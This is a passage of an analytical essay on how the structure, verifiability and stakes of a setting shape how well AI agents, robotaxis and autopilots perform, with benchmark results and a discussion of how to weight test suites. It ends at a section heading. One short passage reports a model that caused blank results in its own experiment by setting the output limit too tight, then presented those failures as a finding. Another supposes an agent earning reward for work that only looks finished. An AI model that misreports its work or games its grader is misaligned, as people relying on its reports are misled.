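Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, made a similar point. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that an AI system can practise in an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the system can start again, make many attempts and get a score. A casual conversation meets none of these conditions well. Once a voice assistant has cut Sam off, for example, it can't restart the conversation as if the interruption hadn't happened.

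Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. But Wei also noted that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record shows that AI does well on checkable tasks but not that it does worse on others.

A task's place in the table can also change. Wei pointed out that people can make a task easier to verify by first writing, for example, an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. This fits Simon's point about preparation, since whoever writes the tests supplies part of the structure.

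### Kind and wicked environments

Quick checks are not enough if their results are misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is late, missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted, and each correct prediction made him more confident.

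Hogarth's later definition, published in 2015 with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, also suits machines. An environment is kind if the setting where people learn closely matches the one where they use what they learned, and wicked if it does not. An agent that practises on clean test machines gets exact feedback within seconds, but this is a wicked environment for learning to work on Dana's laptop, since no practice attempt ever fails because of an old draft or a second hotel bill. Wei's five properties describe how fast an agent can learn, while Hogarth's distinction bears on whether the lessons will still apply in use.

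### Checkable tasks and real work

Two reports from November 2026 show how the same generation of models does on both kinds of task. METR measures progress by time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

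The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimization tasks.

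The models were weaker where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and had graders mark the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt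 and miss the key findings.

The results of these two reports are not directly comparable. A 50% horizon allows an agent to fail half the time, while Epoch AI required it to meet every criterion on a list. Epoch AI's tasks also required models to gather context that a test question would have supplied. The comparisons within each project are better evidence. METR's staff saw the same models do well on coding and badly on test design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

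One of their examples shows how a missing check can hide a mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran, but someone had to ask why so many answers were blank to discover that the output limit had caused the result.

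OpenAI's data fit the theory less well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Code is usually easier to check than research, so checkability can't be the only factor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of these figures, calls the pattern a "jagged frontier", similar to the "jagged edge" that Wei predicted.

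The size of the gap between benchmarks and work is also uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark time horizons are extrapolated from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but it would be hard to explain a gap this large by extrapolation alone.

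### Better models and AI graders

Better models are narrowing the gap, and some people may expect them to close it without new checks. On METR's test-design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two best models in Epoch AI's October round averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 beat that by 17 points in November. In February, one of Epoch AI's researchers tried to hand over his own work to AI, and the attempt failed on every task. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. AI can therefore improve at judgement tasks, though METR's researchers expect progress on them to remain hard to measure.

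Another remedy is to let one AI model grade another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave a vision model the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, then used its output as the reward, so no one had to write a script for each task. The grader sometimes approved failures and rejected successes, so the researchers corrected for its error rates.

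Suppose the grader approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. The correction subtracts the rate of false approvals from the reward, then divides by one minus both error rates:

corrected reward = (reward − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

An approval is now worth about 1.29 and a rejection about −0.14. On average, a failed attempt earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is about zero, and a successful one earns 1, as with a perfect grader.

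Training this way raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 43.2%. The average gain across three operating systems was 12.6 points, about five of which came from the correction. So an AI grader can replace a script, at least for a fairly weak agent on ordinary desktop tasks.

The method still needs some known answers, so the researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the grader's error rates. The correction changes the size of the rewards, but an approved attempt still earns more than a rejected one, so if an agent finds a final screen that looks finished when the work is not, it will keep earning rewards for it. Checking the saved file with a script avoids this particular mistake.

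AI graders are also least proven on open-ended work, where they would be most useful. METR's philosophy task was a grading task, and models did worse at it than people. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Training on such grades would partly teach models to write like the grader.

### Rare situations

A system can have a perfect verifier and still meet things it has never practised. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of oddity that can happen on a car trip, such as a sofa in the road or a chain across an entrance, and each occurs once in 100,000 trips. The chance that a trip meets at least one of them is

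1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

If there are 1,000 rare kinds of situation, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on any trip, a developer who records 10,000 trips will miss about 900 of them. The chance that a particular kind never appears in those trips is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. After 10,000 trips, the chance that the next one brings a new kind has fallen only from 1% to 0.9%.

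Written rules reduce this problem by making different places more alike. Stop signs look nearly the same on every corner, and a fleet of cars may pass thousands of them a day, while a shopkeeper's notice reserving two spaces for bakery customers may exist in only one parking lot in the world. AI agents face the same difference between a standard login page and a file name that one person chose three years ago.

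More data would solve the problem as I have described it so far, because after a million trips a developer would almost certainly have recorded all 1,000 kinds.

 Waymo's cars carry more passengers than that in California in a month.

The answer changes if there are more kinds of oddity and each kind is rarer. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten million trips. A trip still has a 1% chance of meeting one, so a passenger would notice no difference between the two cases. The table shows the chance that the next trip brings a kind of oddity nobody has recorded.

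| Trips recorded | 1,000 kinds, each once in 100,000 trips | 100,000 kinds, each once in ten million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which column better matches real streets. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before the June 2026 recall over closed ramps and the stranding on San Diego's trolley tracks that November, which suggests that some situations are very rare. But the company was also expanding into new cities, and a situation that is rare in one city may be common in the next.

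A system can encounter something new without failing. A car that slows and stops for any solid object it can't identify will handle thousands of unusual objects with one rule. The 1% is therefore an upper limit on the share of trips that could fail for this reason, and a cautious system may fail on far fewer.

Simulation lets a developer repeat a rare event as often as training requires. Training on prepared scenarios improved both the parking models and the AgentHijack agent, but in each case somebody had already thought of the event to simulate. In the first example, engineers could copy about 95 of the 1,000 kinds of event from the 10,000 recorded trips and would have to imagine the rest. Simulations can also misrepresent people. In the medical trial, tests with simulated patients did not predict how the chatbots would fail with real ones.

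Larger models may help more, because they can apply knowledge from other areas. The mathematics results of 2026 are an example, since a problem that nobody has solved is about as unfamiliar as a task can be. GPT-6 Astra's success on live websites in the trial on Mac computers also suggests this, although that trial was small. General knowledge helps most when an oddity resembles something that people have written about. An agent can't use it to work out which of Dana's two hotel bills came later, because that fact exists only in Dana's records and memory.

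### Errors that add up

Long jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a job of *n* steps with probability 0.99^*n*, if every step must succeed and mistakes are independent. That is 74% for 30 steps and 4% for 318. To finish the longer job half the time, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

Real agents can notice and undo some mistakes. If a form rejects an impossible date, the agent can try again, which takes one extra step. The next table keeps the 99% figure and varies the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

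| Share of mistakes repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does about as well on the long job as an agent that repairs none does on the short one. The chance to repair mistakes is probably the most underrated benefit of structure. When a program fails its tests, the programmer learns that something is wrong, often within seconds. The expense site on Dana's laptop will accept $412 as readily as $386, so the mistake surfaces weeks later, if at all. Some mistakes are also impossible to undo, such as sending a message to the wrong person or driving into a bollard.

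The simple formula can also underestimate success, because mistakes are not independent. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 had an average partial score of 77.67% on tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. If it had passed every checkpoint independently at that rate, it would have fully completed about 0.1% of the tasks, but it completed 44.33%. An agent that understands a task tends to pass all its checkpoints, while one that misreads an instruction early can fail a dozen.

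Time horizons support the same conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. If an agent's chance of a mistake were the same for every minute of human work, one that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.9^15, or 21%, of half-hour tasks. Difficulty for AI rises much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three minutes and 30.

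Better models make fewer mistakes per step, and the growth of METR's time horizons from one hour to 27 hours suggests that models have improved greatly. It is less clear that they have learned to repair mistakes that nothing flags. The first agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 seldom did, and Hong's finding that newer models relied on their first attempts suggests that this is still a problem.

### The same task, run again

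An agent may also succeed at a job one day and fail at it the next, which a single score doesn't show. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured this in April 2026 by running agents repeatedly on OSWorld's tasks, which have the same starting state and scoring script every time.

An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42%, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A user who saw it complete one of those tasks would have learned little about whether the next attempt would succeed.

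The researchers also estimated the chance that *k* runs in a row all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. An agent with eight successes in ten runs has an estimated 56/120, or 47%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over all the tasks.

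In the main experiments, each agent ran every task three times. The GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all three times on about 19% of tasks (0.576^3). It did so on 45.4%, which again shows that failures cluster in particular tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out why results varied. The table shows the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

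| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

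Ambiguous instructions lowered scores more than cosmetic changes did. The researchers rewrote each instruction to state what the scoring script checked, without explaining how to do the task, and this alone raised the GPT-5 agent's score by 12 points. OSWorld's tasks are about as tidy as desktop tasks get, yet many of their instructions had more than one reasonable reading, and an ordinary request from Dana would probably be more ambiguous.

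The retries show how much a check helps while an agent is working. Learning that an attempt had failed helped all three agents, and learning what was wrong helped more. But the feedback came from a simulated user that could see the scoring results. A real user would have to notice the mistake first, and Dana might not open the expense claim again until the company questioned it.

Random variation inside the model only partly explained why results differed between runs. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance. When the researchers removed that chance from three smaller agents, two became more reliable and one became less so. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent built on Qwen. Results still differed between runs, probably because small differences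 in what appeared on the screen could lead an agent to act differently.

Learning from earlier runs had mixed results. The researchers gave agents a plan drawn from their previous successes and failures, then refined it once. The GPT-5 agent's three-run score rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. This method also depends on structure, because the same task has to recur and someone has to record which attempts worked.

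Stronger agents are more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of its attempts and completed 61.2% of the tasks every time. Kimi's drop was much larger, from 50.8% to 35.7%. Newer agents should do better still, but one average score isn't enough to tell by how much. Suppose the agent that reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified in August 2026 ran each task three times. It would succeed every time on between 73% of the tasks, if its failures were spread evenly, and 90%, if it always failed the same ones. An agent that always failed the same tasks would be far more useful to Dana, who could learn which jobs not to give it.

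## How high stakes bring rules, money and supervision

Standard signs, quick checks and repeated situations make a setting easier for a machine, and people do more to provide them where failure is serious. They write rules, mark out space, limit the conditions in which the machine may run, record what goes wrong and pay someone to watch. As a result, the machine encounters fewer kinds of situation. In the earlier example, 1,000 rare oddities together turned up on 1% of trips. If a fence kept out 900 of them, that figure would fall to 0.1% without any change to the machine.

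Aircraft are a good test of this account because the same plane and crew move between a carefully prepared setting and a busier one within minutes.

### Landing an airliner and steering it to the gate

Weather was deadly for early pilots. In 1925, the US Post Office found that bad weather caused 76% of its planes' forced landings. A Boeing 247 made the first completely automatic approach and landing in January 1945. A British government unit worked on landing systems for military and civil aircraft from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s.

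Most automatic landings today rely on radio transmitters on the ground, known as the instrument landing system, so the autopilot doesn't have to recognize the runway. It uses one signal, the localizer, to work out whether the plane is left or right of the runway's centreline, and another, the glideslope, to work out whether it is above or below the correct descent path. It then steers to remove the error. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures the plane's height, and the autopilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown.

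A truck or another aircraft near the transmitters can distort the signals, so controllers keep a "critical area" around them clear in poor weather. *Precision Approach Critical Area*, a section of the US controllers' rules, applies the limits for the glideslope when the cloud ceiling is below 800 feet or visibility is below two miles. Once an arriving plane has passed a set point, controllers may not let vehicles or aircraft into the area unless the arriving pilot has seen the runway or is circling to land on another one. According to the official manual, as reproduced by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, pilots must check for notices about faulty signals, should tell controllers that they plan an automatic landing, and should be ready to switch the system off.

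Airlines also use automatic landing in good weather, according to a safety alert from the FAA, the US regulator. Controllers don't have to protect the area around the transmitters then, so the same autopilot can land on the same runway with or without that protection. Flight Safety Foundation describes a notice that followed several reports of fluctuating signals. In some of those cases, the autopilot followed the distorted signal and the plane pitched and rolled too much. The account doesn't include how often this happens, but it shows that the autopilot's performance depends on the clear space around the transmitters. Leaving the area unprotected in clear weather is still reasonable, because the pilots can see the runway and take over.

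Aerospace America reports that automation controls a passenger plane for nearly the whole flight, starting about five seconds after takeoff, while the pilots navigate, communicate and make decisions. After landing, the pilots steer by hand. On the ground, software would need plane positions accurate to the centimetre, whereas accuracy to a few metres is enough to avoid a collision in the air. Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris has about 200 kilometres of taxiways and runways, and controllers read out the route by voice. Boeing (2025) says crews sometimes misunderstand these instructions.

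Taxiing is dangerous too, so stakes do not explain the difference. Boeing reports that ground operations, which include taxiing, account for more than 10% of deaths on commercial airplanes. Structure explains some of the difference, but taxiways also have rules. Levy, Pretorian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conceptual design of an electric semi-autonomous taxiing system for commercial aviation* that taxiing suits automation because planes follow structured paths, and they propose a partly autonomous tug to pull them. Need probably matters as well, since pilots could not land safely in thick fog without help but can usually taxi slowly through it. High stakes may bring the most money where people cannot already do the job.

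Engineers have automated taxiing in tests. FlightGlobal reports that Airbus used cameras and image recognition to make an airliner taxi, take off and land by itself in a two-year project that ended in 2020 after more than 500 flights. In 2025 Boeing tested a small Cessna at a NASA site in California. According to NASA, the plane followed digital instructions to the runway without further input from the pilots. Because the site was "pristine", as Boeing put it, the team simulated the activity of a normal airport.

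Airbus's Optimate project tried a messier setting, putting aircraft controls and automation software in a truck that drove among real planes at Charles de Gaulle. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the project ended in October 2026 after three years and 500 hours on the tarmac. *Airbus at Vivatech* (Min, 2026) reports that the project's head, Jonathan Rigaud, said in June that pilots would go on making the decisions. That month, Levy and colleagues still described pilots as directly controlling commercial planes on the ground. Automatic taxiing is therefore possible, but airlines do not yet rely on it as they do on automatic landing.

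### Factories, homes and Floridi's envelope

Engineers call the space in which a robot can work its envelope. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi used "enveloping" to mean adapting an environment to a machine's limited abilities. His best-known example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers built a sealed box with racks, where hot water and detergent can clean plates without the machine having to recognize them, instead of a robot that scrubs at a sink. An instrumented runway is an envelope in the same sense, and so are the maps that Waymo makes of parking lots.

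A robot arm that welds car bodies often works in a fenced cell, and opening the gate stops the arm. The fence protects workers, because industrial robots can kill people. In 1979, one killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. The fence also makes the arm's job easier by keeping out people, who are the least predictable part of its surroundings. Inside, clamps hold each part in the same position, so the arm can repeat one movement thousands of times.

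Safety explains the fence better than it explains the clamps. Manufacturers pay for clamps because they make the same product over and over, and households pay for dishwashers because they wash up every day, even though breaking a plate does little harm. Repetition can therefore make structure worth paying for where stakes are low, so stakes can explain only part of the pattern.

Household chores are repetitive, but every kitchen has a different layout, people and pets walk through it, and residents don't want fences separating them from a robot. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household chores in a detailed simulation, the winning system earned 26% of the available credit, which included partial credit for unfinished chores. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and planned to pay people to guide it remotely through chores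 it had not learned. Waymo similarly pays remote staff to help its cars.

Home robots have probably improved since then, and the comparison with factories is rough. A home robot has to do dozens of jobs rather than just one, like a welding arm, so the two differ in skill as well as setting. A fairer test would compare how well one robot loads the same dishes in a laboratory kitchen and in a hundred ordinary ones.

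Floridi also worried that enveloping may lead people to adjust their lives to suit machines. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners already pick cables up off the floor. Airports accept much greater restrictions because a crash would kill people, but few families would permanently rearrange a living room to save ten minutes of tidying.

### What happens where failure is cheap

High stakes can justify heavy spending, as an invented example shows. Suppose a runway handles 100,000 landings a year, and its safety equipment and staff cost $1 million a year. If they prevent one $200 million crash per ten million landings, they save an average of $20 a landing, or $2 million a year, so they are worth the money.

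Suppose a driverless car scrapes a bollard once in every 10,000 visits to a parking lot, and each scrape costs $500. That averages five cents a visit, or $5,000 a year for a lot with 100,000 visits. Preventing every scrape would be worth one four-hundredth as much as the runway equipment. No owner would spend $20,000 a year on sensors and an attendant to do it.

A company whose cars visit 10,000 such lots loses $50 million a year, so it could afford to improve the software, which it pays for once, even though no single lot is worth preparing. Low stakes therefore discourage adding structure to a task more than they discourage improving the system's skill. This fits how Waymo and Tesla handled gates, since both changed their software and neither could expect thousands of owners to change their barriers.

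Low-stakes failures also leave fewer records. The aviation notice about distorted signals began with reports of fluctuations from pilots and controllers, but drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, and police figures seldom cover parking lots. Regulators also have less reason to pursue minor cases. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon because the incidents were rare and did little harm. That was a reasonable use of the agency's time, but it removed some of the pressure to fix the remaining faults.

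Small mistakes by AI agents on computers can also go unreported. If an agent saves a file in the wrong folder, the owner will probably just move it, so the developer may have a record of a completed task and no sign that anything went wrong. Robotaxis, by contrast, have sensors that record what the car hits, so Waymo can learn from a scrape even if it never appears in any public count.

### Where stakes and structure come apart

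If high stakes directly improved machines' performance, driverless cars should do well wherever a mistake could kill. Waymo's 2026 recalls are a useful test of this because they involved fast roads where the usual order had broken down.

The first began on 20 April, when a car with nobody inside reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads while it worked on a final one.

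The second concerned freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars to recognize construction zones better and slow down in them. It also made it easier for remote staff to help.

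The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Starting 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state cited repeated entries into construction zones and a separate case in which a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

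A freeway is normally more structured than a city street because traffic on each side moves in one direction and there are no crossings or pedestrians. A closure removes much of this structure. It replaces the painted lanes with cones that may be moved the next night, and puts workers on the road. The stakes stay high or rise, and the cars made mistakes that could have killed someone. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on parking gates, since the reports don't include how many closures the cars handled correctly.

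Waymo's responses suggest that stakes affect how quickly people act. It restricted driving on the day of the flood and decided on a recall four days later. It restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes. Its cars began hitting gates and chains in December 2022, but the final software fix did not reach every car until December 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo can keep cars off a flooded road more easily than out of every place with a gate, its fleet was much smaller in 2022, and it may have become quicker at dealing with faults.

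School buses are a harder case for this account. A clear written rule requires drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, and breaking it could kill a child. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November because Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped buses, mostly after the company changed its software to deal with the problem. Rules, high stakes and attention from regulators were not enough here; a rule helps a car only if the software can reliably tell when it applies.

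The other recall that Waymo filed in November involved a police officer directing traffic. A car obeyed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A person would probably have waited, since an officer who is hidden for a moment is still in charge of the junction. The stakes were high, but that rule was largely unwritten.

High stakes make structure more likely but don't guarantee it, and low stakes don't rule it out. Board games have low stakes but complete rules, because two players cannot start until they agree on them. Medical advice carries high stakes, but the conversations in the chatbot trial had little structure, and the people who used the chatbots did no better than the control group.

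High stakes can also make machines look more capable than they are by keeping weak ones out of public view. Regulators and companies are slow to let a machine do dangerous work, so people mostly see machines that have passed years of tests. An Airbus plane had taxied by itself by 2020, but airline pilots were still steering in 2026. A clumsy cleaning robot can go on sale much sooner. Part of the apparent gap in performance between serious and trivial tasks may therefore come from how early the public sees the failures.

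### Whether a slow car should find it easier

Low stakes should help machines in one way, by giving them time to correct mistakes. A car moving at walking pace can stop, reverse and try again, while a plane close to touchdown has seconds to get things right. This alone would suggest that machines do best in parking lots.

The argument is partly correct. Slow speeds do make parking lots safer, and AI systems are much easier to train when their mistakes do little harm. A chess program can lose a million practice games at no cost beyond electricity, but engineers train autopilots in simulators because they can't let real airliners crash.

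But trying again helps only if something reveals that the first attempt failed. In the repeated runs on OSWorld, retries helped because a simulated user with access to the score told the agents when they had failed. Dana's expense site accepts the wrong amount without showing an error, so an agent there has no reason to try again. When a car drives into a chain, the collision reveals the mistake, but only after the damage is done.

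A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake. At least 15 of the 24 freeway incidents that Waymo listed in its two construction recalls happened on just three days, which suggests that similar software failed in similar ways under similar conditions. Retrying works better when the machine does something different, such as asking a person.

Stopping also causes problems. A robotaxi that halts whenever it is unsure will hardly ever hurt anyone in a parking lot, but it may block the aisle while the passenger waits at the door. Low stakes reduce the harm from each failure, but not necessarily the number of failures.

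They should help most where the machine records its own mistakes and somebody uses the records. If so, robotaxis should improve faster at avoiding bollards, because hitting one shows up in the sensor data, than at working out who goes first in a crowded aisle. Computer agents should improve faster at tasks where failure produces an error message than at tasks like Dana's claim.

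## How much weight informal settings should get in agent tests

Testers can catch small failures that users never report, but only in the settings they test. If a test suite leaves out informal settings (unstructured ones, such as parking lots and cluttered laptops) or gives them a tiny share of the score, an agent can rank first while often failing at everyday jobs.

### What agent benchmarks count now

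In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the whole US labour market. They used O\*NET to build two classifications of work. One runs from broad fields, such as legal work, down to single duties, such as preparing an accounting entry. The other lists activities that many jobs share, such as gathering information or dealing with other people.

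GPT-5 labeled each benchmark task with every category it involved. Large benchmarks contain many similar tasks, so the researchers drew them in small batches until new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 to classify. Two people checked 90 of the results, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

The great majority of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers, and most of those tasks involved programming. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, which the benchmarks hardly tested.

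Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results. That fits Wei's point that a benchmark needs easy verification to become popular. But the researchers inferred this motive from the pattern without asking the designers, who may also choose programming because they know it well or because coding agents sell.

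The study sorted tasks by occupation and activity, so it can't show what share of them is informal. For example, a legal task can have a definite answer, while a programming request can be vague. O\*NET also covers only paid work, so it excludes activities such as grocery shopping and chatting with friends.

Tasks can also become tidier as researchers turn them into a benchmark. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,715 office tasks collected from people who do such work. Experts kept the 595 that met a real need and had a clear description and a clear product. Further screening left 282, from which the researchers chose 100. They also removed subjective requirements that they could not score reliably. Each step was sensible, but the final tasks were probably more structured than the original requests.

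### From results to a combined score

A suite usually produces a single number by multiplying the success rate in each setting by that setting's weight and adding the results:

combined score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *s* is a success rate, *w* is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A task should count as a success only if the work is finished. The best models in Epoch AI's October tests met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

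Suppose Agent A succeeds at 95% of formal tasks and 60% of informal ones, while Agent B succeeds at 88% and 80%. In a test suite that is 90% formal, A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 and B scores 87.2. If 70% of what people ask the agents to do is informal, then at the same success rates A would complete 70.5% of requests and B 82.4%, so B would be more useful to most people despite its lower test score.

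Agent A scores seven points higher than agent B on formal tasks, and B scores 20 points higher on informal ones. B therefore scores higher overall when informal tasks carry more than 7 / (7 + 20), or about 26%, of the weight. To choose between these agents, a suite designer only needs to decide whether informal tasks should carry more or less than that.

The next table shows how the usual ways of choosing weights would score them.

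| Where the weights come from | Informal weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally, and 90% are formal | 10% | 91.5 | 87.2 |
| Both settings count equally | 50% | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| How often people use each setting | 70% | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| How much human labour each setting would take | 28% | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| How much money failures would cost | About 1% | 94.6 | 87.9 |

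### Counting every task equally

Giving every task the same weight makes settings with more tasks count for more. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, three covering programming, workplace software and online shopping contain 49,104 of the 72,342 tasks. In a plain average of all the tasks, those three would make up 68% of the score, mostly because their designers could produce tasks in bulk.

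*AlphaEval* (2026) avoided this by averaging scores within each of six fields of work and then averaging the six results. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so a human resources task counts about twice as much as a procurement task. The paper's reason was that an agent is ready for use only if it is competent in every field.

Giving each group of settings equal weight keeps a large group from dominating a small one, but the designer still has to define the groups. If a designer splits driving into streets, freeways and parking lots, parking lots get a third of the weight. If the designer also separates garages from open lots, parking gets half. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how people will use a system, but they still depend on the designer's judgment.

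### Weighting by use

John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, developed a method for testing software according to how people use it. Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In practice, it lists each thing the software does, with its probability.

Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives the example of a call-forwarding service where fax calls made up 17% of use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. If testing has to stop early, the functions people use most will have had the most testing.

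Musa reported that after AT&T applied his wider approach to a telephone switching system, customer-reported problems fell to a tenth and testing took half as long. This is weak evidence about the profile alone, because the approach also included reliability targets and other changes, and Musa taught courses in it.

Musa thought usage figures were easier to find than engineers expected, because the business side of a company often already had them. AI companies have even more usage data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool that Epoch AI built from metadata on 8.3 million ChatGPT messages to show how people use ChatGPT.

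Usage logs undercount the tasks an agent does badly, because people stop asking for them. If an agent keeps getting Dana's expense claims wrong, Dana will file them by hand, and the logs will show fewer informal tasks than Dana would like to hand over. A tester who based weights on those logs would give little weight to the setting where the agent most needs to improve. It would be better to ask people what they were trying to get done, whether or not they used an agent.

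Weights based on use also give little weight to rare events. Statisticians writing in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) argued that a description of use must include rare and exceptional situations as well as typical ones. But a test suite that samples situations in proportion to their frequency may still miss the rare ones. If something happens once in 10,000 uses, a suite of 200 tasks drawn this way has only a 2% chance of containing it.

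### Weighting by economic value

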